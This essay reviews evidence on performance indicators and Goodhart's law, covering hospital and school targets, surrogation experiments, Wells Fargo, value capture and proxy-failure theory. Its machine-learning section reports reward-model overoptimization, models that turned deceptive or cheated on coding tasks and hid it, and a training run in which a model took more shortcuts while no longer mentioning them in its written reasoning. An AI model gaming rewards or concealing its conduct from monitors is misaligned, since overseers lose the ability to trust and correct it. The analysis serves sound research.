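Both sides of the dispute are probably partly right. Four embarrassed hospitals could have improved their surgery while surgeons elsewhere in the state turned away risky patients, and either change would lower the published death rate. There is strong evidence that surgeons selected patients, but weaker evidence that selection explains the entire fall in deaths, because nobody has separated the two effects among patients who were equally ill.

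### Pooling the studies

Single studies disagree, so it helps to combine them. In *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016), Ed Gerrish pooled 2,188 estimated effects from 49 studies. Performance management, which means measuring an organisation's results and using the figures to run it, had a small positive effect on average. The effect was two to three times as large where organisations also used the management practices that experts recommend.

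This counts against any claim that indicators usually make public services worse on the outcomes researchers measure. The finding about good practice is harder to interpret, because organisations that follow expert advice may have better managers, who would have got better results from any system. The number of effects also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because each study contributed about 45 on average, and estimates from the same schools or hospitals tend to share the same errors.

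Monica Franco-Santos and David Otley reviewed research on the harms of performance management in *Reviewing and Theorizing the Unintended Consequences of Performance Management Systems* (2018). The harms they identified include gaming, manipulated information, attention to some goals at the expense of others, changed relationships at work, and an "illusion of control", in which managers believe the system gives them more control than it does. The review is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but, like Muller's book, it cannot show how common these harms are. Its long list of harms should not be weighed directly against the small average benefit Gerrish found, because the two reviews address different questions.

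Gerrish's average can't settle the matter either, because a meta-analysis uses the outcomes that the original researchers chose, and these are often the indicators that the organisation was trying to raise. If a meta-analysis had included the Chicago classrooms and used their original scores, the classrooms where cheating probably occurred would have contributed the largest gains. A meta-analysis would also count a study of deaths among New York's bypass patients as a success for performance management, but could count a study of the state's heart attack patients over the same years as a failure.

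Adding more studies does not solve this problem. Suppose a system of targets raises maths scores by ten points and lowers history scores by ten, and all 49 studies measure only maths. The pooled effect is a gain of ten points. Another 50 studies of maths would make that figure more precise but would still leave out the fall in history scores.

A meta-analysis could do better by recording whether each outcome affected anyone's pay, job or reputation, and averaging the two groups separately. A gain that appeared only in outcomes with these stakes would probably reflect gaming or a shift of effort. The comparison would still leave out any purpose that nobody had found a way to measure.

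## Laboratory experiments on mistaking the measure for the goal

The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets presumably knew that their pupils had not learned the material. Researchers could find signs of such cheating in the test records, but they can't tell from those records whether an honest teacher has come to think that a good class is simply one with high scores. This confusion is called surrogation, and accounting researchers have tried to produce it in experiments since the early 2010s.

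### Losing sight of the difference

In 1975 the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri used the word "surrogates" for things that convey information about the state of something else. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name "surrogation" to what happens when managers forget that a measure only represents a goal and act as though it were the goal. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may survey them, and its managers may come to treat a high survey score as satisfaction itself.

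Somebody who games a measure knows that it is not the goal, whereas surrogation means mistaking the measure for the goal. The two can look identical while a reward is in place. Suppose a council pays its librarian a bonus for loans. Cutting the loan period would add 5,000 recorded loans a year without lending anybody an extra book, while opening an advice desk would add no loans but help 600 people with forms. Both a librarian who games the figures and one who surrogates would cut the loan period. If the council then abolished the bonus and asked which plan was better for readers, the first would choose the advice desk, but the second would still cut the loan period.

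The remedies differ as well. An independent check of the figures may deter someone who games them, but it will do little about a librarian who reports honestly and believes that more loans mean a better library.

Researchers don't always distinguish surrogation from gaming. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, gives the example of lecturers who surrogate by raising their students' grades late in the semester to get better evaluations. Lecturers who do this on purpose know that it doesn't improve their teaching, so they are gaming. Akinyele also allows that managers may surrogate "consciously or subconsciously", which removes most of the distinction.

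### Answering an easier question

Choi and colleagues used attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, to explain surrogation. The idea is that people who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier, related one without noticing.

The usual illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* explains that people seem to replace the calculation with the easier task of splitting the total into a large part and a small part.

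A company can more easily tell whether its survey score rose than whether its customers are happy. Harris and Tayler, in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, point out that a metric gives an abstract strategy a form people can grasp. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, their article names three conditions for surrogation, in which the metric replaces the strategy: the strategy is fairly abstract, the metric is concrete and easy to notice, and the employee accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously.

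The analogy is imperfect. A person who gets the puzzle wrong can find the mistake in seconds by checking the sum, but a manager has no such check on whether customers are happy, so the error could last much longer. Organisations also choose their measures deliberately, whereas attribute substitution is quick and unconscious. Attribute substitution may explain why a manager stops noticing the gap between score and satisfaction, but it can't explain why the company chose the survey.

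### One measure or several

Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself, more when their pay depended on one measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. A single measure can easily replace the goal, but a manager with several presumably has to think about what they have in common, which brings the goal back to mind.

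Self-interest can produce the same pattern whenever managers' choices affect their pay. A manager whose bonus depends only on the survey score gains by raising that score, even if service suffers. If the bonus also depends on complaints and repeat purchases, neglecting service reduces it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this behavior without assuming that anyone mistakes the score for good service.

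In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) tested how well involvement in strategy protects managers from surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Consulting staff may therefore not help them keep the goal in view if someone else makes the decision.

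The researchers concluded that choosing the strategy appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. Later experiments reduced it in other ways, so "necessary" was too strong. The remedy is also unavailable to many people under audit, such as nurses, who can't choose the government's health policy.

### When nothing depends on the number

Ridgway warned that people take even a purely informative measure as a definition of their job. If so, surrogation should occur without any reward. *Surrogation* (2018), by Black and colleagues, examines whether it does and considers the roles of measurement and mental effort. Bill Tayler, who also worked on the earlier experiments, says in Roland Berger's *Making your numbers* that the later research found people focus on a number even without an incentive, once they understand that somebody is collecting it.

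Pay can't explain this result, but participants could have responded this way without confusing the measure with the goal. An employee who learns that head office collects only survey scores may reasonably infer that head office cares about those scores. An experimenter who mentions only one measure when describing an invented company gives participants a similar hint.

*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* looked more directly at how people process measures by recording brain activity while they read phrases describing measures and strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people read about measures than when they read about strategies. Greater brain activity and slower answers were associated with less surrogation.

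The first finding supports one step of the explanation, that people process a measure as something concrete. That result isn't very surprising, because a phrase about survey scores is more concrete than one about delighting customers. The second finding fits the idea that avoiding surrogation takes effort, as solving the bat-and-ball puzzle does. But it is only a correlation, and people who care more about getting the answer right might both think longer and surrogate less. Tayler told Roland Berger that the difference between brain regions also explains why people rarely change their political positions in response to facts, but responses to phrases about business are weak evidence for that claim.

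### Letting managers change the measures

If people surrogate because they stop thinking about the gap between a measure and a goal, a system that makes them think about it should help. Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang tested one such system in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023). The four conditions of their experiment on investment in product innovation combined a flexible or inflexible system of measures with a more or less changeable business environment. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more changeable and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

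The researchers explain their reasoning in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, using the example of a car company that wants to be innovative. If the company counts the new features on each model, its managers might keep adding gadgets. In a flexible system, managers who noticed that customers had begun to want better after-sales service could add a measure of that. Asking whether a measure still fits reminds managers that it is only a stand-in for the goal. They have less reason to ask in a stable environment, which may be why flexibility made less difference there.

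Letting managers rewrite the measures makes gaming easier, because they can pick flattering ones. It also stops outsiders from comparing one department with another. A ministry that worries about hospitals altering their figures is unlikely to let each hospital decide what to count.

According to Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that having people explain their choices in words reduced both gaming and surrogation, the belief that the measure is reality, without any change to the measure. A technician whose boss counts problems closed per shift may close them quickly and badly. If he has to write down why he handled a case as he did, he must at least think about whether he fixed it. Bentley's experiment is unusual in treating gaming and surrogation as separate outcomes. In an audited organisation, however, the explanations could easily become more records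 for inspectors, and staff would learn to write what inspectors like to read.

### The water treatment plant

Akinyele's experiment shows how hard surrogation is to measure. Eighty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, imagined managing an invented city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by changing the chemicals. A consultant offered nine options, all within the acceptable range for water quality, but the options that saved more money left more microorganisms in the water. Participants read that poorer water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill.

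Half the participants received a fixed sum of 100,000 "lira", worth $5. The others earned 20 per cent of whatever they saved the plant. Akinyele also varied the culture of the city council. Half the participants read that the council was rigid and wanted the greatest possible savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and half read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. Each person's surrogation score was the number of the option they chose, from one to nine.

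| Pay | Rigid council | Flexible council | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Share of savings | 7.20 | 6.76 | 6.98 |

People who earned a share of the savings chose much cheaper and dirtier water, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that pay changes choices. Akinyele also takes it as confirmation of the 2012 result, but it is almost no evidence about surrogation, because anyone who simply wanted more money would also have picked a high-numbered option, even while fully understanding that it made the water worse. Savings were also a competing aim that the instructions had told participants to pursue, not a stand-in for safe water.

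The council's culture made no significant difference (p = 0.345). Participants had noticed the culture, since they rated the two councils very differently when asked. But with 40 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a gap of about one and a half options, so they don't rule out a moderate effect. Akinyele also suggests that the payment scheme may have overshadowed the description of the culture, which was only a few sentences about a fictional council.

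### Wells Fargo

Writers on surrogation most often mention the case of the American bank Wells Fargo. Under pressure to sell each customer more products, its employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without permission, a scandal that became public in 2016. UNSW BusinessThink treats the case as a famous example of surrogation, in which the number of accounts per customer replaced the strategy behind it.

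Most of the known facts about the employees point to ordinary incentives. They had quotas, their pay depended partly on sales, and managers followed the sales figures daily. The bank's own investigation, quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021), blamed a distorted sales culture and performance system that, together with aggressive management, pressured employees to sell unwanted products. The magazine also quotes *Harvard Business Review*, which described the employees' response as rational. Most importantly, people who fake a number must usually understand how it differs from the thing it represents, and a clerk who opens an account in a customer's name without asking knows that the customer does not want it.

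Surrogation is more plausible among the bank's executives. An executive who never met the customers saw only that accounts per customer were rising, and might have sincerely believed this proved the bank was serving them better. The bank's decentralised structure made the scale of the problem hard to see, which would have helped this belief survive. But executives also had reasons to welcome good figures and not ask where they came from. Showing surrogation would require evidence of what they thought when they had nothing to gain, such as private notes in which they judged whether customers were content by the number of accounts they held.

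After the scandal the bank replaced its single emphasis with several measures of how it treated customers, as Harris and Tayler recommend. This change fits the 2012 experiments, but it would also be a sensible response to gaming, so it doesn't help to identify the cause.

*Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler in MIT Sloan Management Review, objects that blaming metrics for such behaviour is like blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The reply is right that senior managers set the quotas and should answer for them. But the comparison fits surrogation less well, because a speedometer measures what the driver wants to know, whereas the number of accounts was only a sign of something else. If people confuse the measure with the goal without noticing, holding managers responsible won't be enough to prevent it.

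### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a related change that need not involve any mistake. He tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal.

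In Nguyen's definition, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They then encounter a simplified version of one of those values in their surroundings, usually as a number. This version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they do not adapt it to their own circumstances.

Surrogation is a confusion about what a number represents, while value capture is a change in what governs a person's choices. John might readily agree that steps are not the same as health, let alone friendship, and still cancel the dinner because he had come to want steps more than the evening.

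Nguyen calls it "wholesale" capture when people also change how they describe their values, like someone who entered a career for joy and now cares only about the money. In "application" capture, the description stays the same. An academic may say throughout her career that she values truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. Application capture is hard to detect because she would still give the same answer if an interviewer asked her what mattered. It is also the kind of capture that most resembles surrogation.

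Nguyen's explanation of why people give in goes beyond attribute substitution. People tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are familiar. A clear score, like a game, also spares them the strain of weighing values against each other. A shared score helps strangers understand them, since a stranger may not understand why somebody loves an odd old comedy but can see at once that 10,000 is more than 8,000. The last two attractions are close to what Power calls the "pull" of performance facts.

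Nguyen treats the existence of value capture as well documented, relying heavily on Espeland and Sauder's work on law schools. Nguyen argues that the schools may only have followed incentives, but that most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake. The evidence about students is weaker than it looks, because it comes largely from online discussions, and law firms hired by rank, so applicants who wanted a good job had a practical reason to talk about it. Nguyen's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, avoids part of this problem. The United Nations attached long warnings to the index and no money depended on it, yet governments became intent on climbing it. They may still have wanted the prestige, as the hospitals in Wisconsin did.

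Nguyen's most detailed case is autobiographical. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen recalls entering philosophy out of love for questions about beauty and the meaning of life, then encountering a ranking of journals and departments in graduate school. The highly ranked journals mostly wanted technical work on narrow problems, and Nguyen became obsessed with climbing the ranking and wrote philosophy that was boring to write. Jobs in philosophy depend on publications, so incentives certainly played a part, but they don't explain the obsession or Nguyen's later realisation that anyone who wanted rewards of that kind could have become a lawyer.

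### What the captured person loses

An earlier version of Nguyen's definition, set out in The Inexact Sciences, also required that "our lives get worse". In the 2024 paper, Nguyen drops this condition and insists that value capture is not always wrong. This is an improvement because evidence can now show whether value capture does harm.

The paper's main argument for harm is that people live better when they adjust their values in light of experience. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of mastering harder and harder climbs, and was miserable. Climbing improved once Nguyen looked for elegant routes and tried to move on them with control. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would not have made that change.

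Institutions can't easily let people adjust their measures in this way. Medieval England measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it might be small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it was. A distant official needs acres, which are the same everywhere but don't show whether a family could live on them. An institution's measures work across many places because they omit local detail, so better measures won't remove the problem.

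This argument concerns the good of the person who adopts the measure, which limits its use against audits. Nguyen learned something important about his own work from being bored, but a surgeon who is bored by a hand-washing checklist learns nothing from that about whether it protects patients. When a job's purpose is someone else's welfare, a fixed outside standard may be valuable precisely because the worker can't tailor it.

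### Games and jobs

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen compares institutional measures with the scores in games. Players adopt a goal, such as collecting the most sheep, for a different purpose, such as an absorbing evening. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, the book holds that scores can be liberating in games because players choose them, drop them when the game ends, and can refuse to play again. Employers' scores have none of these features, and someone who ignores the targets at work may be fired.

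In the paper, it hardly matters whether people freely choose to be captured, because the harm lies in adopting a standardised value that fits them badly. Nguyen had tried to base the argument on autonomy but gave up, since even the most independent people get many of their values from others. The book gives more weight to who designs the scoring systems. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen said the worry is that people stop designing their own and let large institutions do it.

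Nguyen has tried handing over that control to students in a class on the ethics of technology, who now design their own grading system by vote. Nguyen was pleased with the system but valued the students' arguments about the purpose of education more. The 2013 experiment suggests that the power to choose may have mattered more than the arguments, but the students had both, so the class doesn't show which mattered more. For people whose employers won't share control, the book recommends ironic distance, such as wanting subscribers only as a means to reach an audience and being willing to give some up. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen as admitting "I don't have a great answer here" about whether people can really stop playing somebody else's game.

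### When adopting a measure is reasonable

Nguyen accepts using a simple measure as long as people check it against their original goal. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can't weigh that goal every time they reach a staircase, so it makes sense to aim for 10,000 steps a day for a few months and then check whether they feel better. If they don't, they can drop the target or add another. But they have to notice when it is time to check, and many people told Nguyen that they had started wearing a Fitbit for their health and years later had forgotten about health.

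Large groups have a stronger reason to adopt a fixed measure, because millions of people can't cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates together unless they agree on what to count. Some quantities also keep their meaning across places. Unlike mental health, deaths are counted in much the same way everywhere. In such cases a shared measure may be worth the loss of local detail, but a national standard of what to enjoy in music would bring little benefit. Nguyen recommends keeping large-scale measures for large-scale projects and leaving other values to towns, families or individuals.

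A group that sets its own targets can still lose sight of what those targets leave out. Nguyen once joined humanities departments that were defending themselves against budget cuts. They agreed to demand 5 per cent more posts and, over a longer period, 20 per cent more representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to ask for creative new colleagues, but the group needed targets that successive representatives could track for years, and nobody could track creativity. The professors understood what they had left out, but a later representative who inherits only the two percentages may not know that anyone wanted creativity.

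### An hour in an invented firm

Unlike ethnographies and memoirs, experiments assign people to schemes at random, so a difference between the groups must come from the scheme. They therefore provide more credible evidence than managers' recollections about the effects of choosing a strategy or being able to change the measures. They cannot show how common surrogation is in workplaces, or how long it lasts.

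Participants learn about the firm, its purpose and its measure within minutes. They have no patients or pupils, and none of them trained for years to serve the firm's customers. A nurse who sees frightened patients is reminded daily that the satisfaction score is incomplete, so laboratory results may exaggerate how easily professionals mistake the measure for the goal. The results may also understate how easily this happens, because participants forget the measure when they leave, while a nurse may hear the score at every meeting for twenty years. Nobody can tell from the experiments which influence is stronger.

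In the laboratory, an experimenter can also state the firm's real strategy and identify choices that depart from it. Most organisations lack such a clear standard. In a university, for example, people disagree about what good teaching is, and a lecturer who relies on student evaluations may have decided, after some thought, that students are the best judges. A researcher would need to know the lecturer's reasons before calling that surrogation.

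A study could come closer to testing what happens over a career by showing hospital staff pairs of imaginary cases in which the indicator favours one decision and the patient's interest favours another. Their answers would have no consequences for them. The study would ask them the same kind of question in their first week and every year afterwards. It would also have to follow those who resign, in case most of them are people who doubt the indicator.

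## What the evidence implies for proxy objectives in general

Many of the failures in hospitals and schools did not depend on what anyone believed, including whether they mistook the measure for the goal. In principle, the same failures could occur wherever a proxy for the real goal determines what gets chosen or rewarded, whether in a ministry, a market or a computer program.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

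Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with height and basketball skill.

- Regressional failure comes from noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because other things matter too. Similarly, a law school may rank 24th instead of 26th only because of noise in the data.
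- Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. High output is probably a good sign in most factories, but Ridgway's production managers neglected repairs when they tried to set monthly records.
- Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Good players tend to be tall, but practising basketball will not make anyone taller. Law school careers officers raised the employment rate by tracking down graduates who already had jobs.
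- Adversarial failure occurs when somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. Aspiring players may lie about their height, and ambulance control room staff in Wiltshire changed the recorded response times.

The same act can belong to different categories depending on who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure causal if a teacher who wants her pupils to learn raises their marks by hand, but adversarial if she answers to a school board that wants them to learn. They also distinguish people who already had other aims from people whose motive came from the reward. They call the second case a "cobra effect", after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. Much of the gaming of hospital targets fits the second case, because managers had less reason to falsify waiting times before their jobs depended on those figures.

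A proxy can also fail without cheating or misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

### Noise alone

Suppose a funder scores research proposals, and each score equals the proposal's true value plus an independent error. Value and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. One proposal scores 4. Its value and its error add up to 4, and nothing makes one likely to be larger than the other, so the expected value is 2. In general:

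expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of the value, a score of 4 would imply an expected value of only 1.

A funder who takes the score at face value will be disappointed, but the proposal is still a better choice than one that scored 2, whose expected value is 1. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises choosing the highest score when noise is the only problem. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided", while Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call it the easiest kind of failure to beat. Both are right, because the funder cannot remove the gap between score and value but can predict its average size and allow for it.

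Noise of this kind leads people to overestimate the value of what they have chosen, but it does not make strong selection harmful. It therefore cannot explain why a homework club closed or a patient lost follow-up appointments.

### How wrong a score can be

The result changes if the error is occasionally enormous. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and their abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A test measures everyone exactly, except that a computer fault adds 1,000 points to the scores of ten random people. An employer who hires the top 1,000 gets an average ability of about 95, because ten wrong scores have little effect on a group that large. If the employer hires only the top 20, the average falls to about 75. The top ten are the people affected by the fault, and their average ability is about 50, the same as if they had been chosen at random.

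El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of strong optimisation depends on how extreme the gap between proxy and goal can be. If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly, and stricter selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal has a maximum and the gap follows an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the goal eventually stops improving, and further selection neither helps nor harms it.

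Selecting on a proxy is dangerous when the gap between the proxy and the goal follows a power law, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible. As selection gets stronger, the goal improves at first but later falls back to the level it would have had with no selection. Among top scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal can even become negative. A weak candidate needs a huge error to pass a high threshold, and under a power law an error that large tends to overshoot it by a long way. The weakest candidates in the top group therefore tend to have the highest scores.

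For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49 per cent may do more harm than good. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995. Few indicators in schools or hospitals could come close. The rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the goal itself also follows a power law, harm can begin only at much stronger selection, and if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the gap between score and goal, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top. We therefore cannot tell from a correlation measured in ordinary conditions whether strong optimisation is safe.

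El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved that the harm can be unlimited if the errors are most extreme where the goal is worst. This is a realistic worry for institutions, because a hospital that is doing badly has the most reason to alter its records. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined two cases in which the gap and the goal are related. When both were normally distributed and the goal varied more than the gap, selection still improved the goal. In the other case, large errors went with low values of the goal, and selection drove the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, it did so faster when extreme errors were less common, so one has to know where extreme errors occur as well as how common they are.

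It helps to ask what limits the error in a proxy measure. An ambulance trust could improve its figures only so far by altering response times, whereas the two Florida librarians who invented a borrower could record as many loans to him as they liked.

### Accurate proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also be free of error and still omit things that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some features of the world. Maximising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used for that feature could have raised the proxy instead.

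This need not make things worse overall. Suppose happiness and beauty matter equally but only happiness is measurable. In Neth's example, a society that spends everything on happiness gets 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the society started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually does harm if the proxy omits a feature that already contributes so much that losing it would leave things worse than they are now. Similarly, in the multitask model, the damage is greatest where workers were already doing valuable work that nobody measured. Neth's result does not require a worker who responds to pay, so it applies to a much wider range of systems. But it describes only the end point of maximisation, and a ministry or a company may stop long before that.

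### Is failure inherent?

John and colleagues make the broadest claim about proxies, calling proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems" in their title. They begin with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. People delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

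John and colleagues describe a "regulator" that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" on the basis of a proxy. They argue that a regulator can rarely do without a proxy, because it often cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and it needs a common scale to choose between options. Pressure towards failure arises under two conditions: the proxy has consequences for the agents, and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well.

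A proxy can displace the purpose it stands for without anyone intending it. In the brain, for instance, dopamine helps signal which actions are worth repeating. Many addictive drugs raise that signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug.

The claim is weaker than it may sound, because other factors can limit the effect of a pressure. Grades may inflate and still put students in the right order. Some animal signals are so closely tied to the animal's condition that it cannot fake them. Competition between regulators, such as rival companies, can also limit the effect.

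The journal published the article with commentaries, two of which raise problems that matter for institutions. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers argue that the framework misses intentional misunderstanding. In their example, a landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. The tenant understood the request and exploited its wording, so the failure did not come from a poor proxy for a goal that was hard to express. A better measure would not solve the problem, because adding conditions to the request would only give a determined tenant more loopholes. Ullman and Bridgers offer this as an extension of the theory, not a refutation.

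Milind Watve complains that the article hardly covers academia, where several groups benefit from the same proxy. Journals gain prestige from citations, researchers gain jobs from publishing in prestigious journals, and funders avoid the work of reading the research. Each group has a reason to keep the others dependent on citation counts. This could explain why academics keep using a measure they criticise, even if Power is wrong about the effect of habit.

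John and colleagues admit that words such as "goal" and "agent" are anthropomorphic when applied to peahens and brain circuits, but defend them as useful shorthand that implies no awareness. This seems reasonable. The theory's breadth is a more serious problem, because it can explain a proxy's failure by pressure and its survival by a constraint. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis about complexity. A researcher could do so by ranking indicators in advance according to how many ways people could raise them without serving the purpose, then checking whether the highest-ranked indicators diverge from that purpose soonest.

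### Rewards in machine learning

In machine learning, researchers can increase the pressure on a proxy step by step, an experiment no health service would permit. Developers often train a chatbot with a "reward model", a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a separate "gold" score in place of people's real preferences so they could track it alongside the reward model's score, the proxy. Neth compares their results to the standard picture of proxy failure, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true goal rises and then falls.

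Gao and colleagues also gave an example of how causal failure could arise. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, but they warned that stronger models might behave differently. Neth cites studies from 2025 in which some models became deceptive when trained on users' feedback, and others cheated on coding tasks and obscured what they had done.

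Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a particularly clear case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

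The written reasoning had been an indicator of the model's conduct, and the penalty turned it into a target. American police forces produced a similar result under President Nixon's crackdown on crime by recording fewer offences. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is like counting library loans without letting the count affect anyone's pay.

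A more speculative case is the use of AI to write and review research. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites Power in arguing that scientists predictably turn from checking work to managing output once their careers depend on low-effort signals of quality. AI makes plausible papers easier to produce, but reviewers have no more time to check them.

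Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and its reviewers can check 500 properly. They judge the rest by appearance, and their errors vary as much as the papers' true quality does. The formula in the paper gives a correlation of 0.89 between scores and quality. If submissions double and reviewers can still check only 500, the correlation falls to 0.80. (The formula in effect averages a check and a guess for every paper. If reviewers check some papers fully and others not at all, the figures should be 0.82 and 0.76.)

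Authors' incentives can change more abruptly. Suppose that effort spent on a paper's soundness adds at most 0.7 to its score, while the same effort spent on polishing its appearance adds 1 if no reviewer checks the paper and nothing if a reviewer does. When reviewers check half the papers, polishing adds 0.5 on average, so authors still have a reason to do sound work. When reviewers check only a quarter, polishing adds 0.75, and an author who cares only about the score stops trying to be right. The scores would still look fairly trustworthy for a while, because the correlation was high when the incentive disappeared.

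You et al. go too far in calling this collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while submissions and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. Their model leaves out that many scientists want to be right whether or not anybody checks. Their remedy is more convincing. They want AI tools to help check the evidence itself instead of predicting a human reviewer's score. They mention an experiment at a 2024 conference in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but fabricated justifications could pass. The checklist is close to Power's "control of control" because it doesn't examine the work itself, as running the code behind a result would.

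### Where the comparison with institutions breaks down

As Power argued, institutions choose indicators partly because they can defend them to outsiders. Developers training a program need a reward that a computer can calculate repeatedly. Both requirements favour what is easy to record. But a developer who finds a better reward can start a new training run, while a minister who drops a published target has to explain the decision to voters.

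People inside an institution can also object. Heart surgeons told researchers that they were turning away risky patients, and law school deans explained in public what the ranking left out. Such complaints may be self-interested, but outsiders can still learn from them where to look for harm. A program's written reasoning may reveal a badly designed reward even if the program does not protest, though Google's accident suggests that developers can easily lose this source of information.

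People may also come to believe in the indicator, through surrogation (treating the measure as the goal) or the habits that Power described. Training an AI system requires neither belief nor habit, since it strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward. The claim that indicators persist despite criticism therefore doesn't carry over to the system, although it might apply to the company that trains it. Staff who have spent years raising a benchmark score may be as reluctant to drop it as university managers are to drop their own indicators.

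Two other differences affect how far the evidence applies to model training. The first is that employees get tired, have other duties and often care about their patients or pupils, all of which limits how hard they optimise an indicator. A training process can try vast numbers of variations, so a loophole that no hospital manager would find may matter a great deal. The second difference is that developers can repeat the same training with a different reward and compare the results, while economists had to wait for devolution to compare England with Scotland.

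### Remedies and their costs

Using several measures helps most against noise. If two scores have independent errors, each as variable as the true value, an average score of 4 implies an expected value of 2.67, compared with 2 for a single score of 4. If both scores contain the same error, the second adds nothing. Extra measures can also protect neglected work. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science and art zero weight, so even a crude measure of them may help. In the laboratory, paying managers on several measures also reduced surrogation.

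Using several measures requires more testing, more paperwork and harder decisions about how to weight them. Weighting was the problem with the US Air Force's combined score. Extra tests don't protect against a teacher who is willing to alter all of them. Neth also notes that a set of measures still leaves out whatever nobody can measure.

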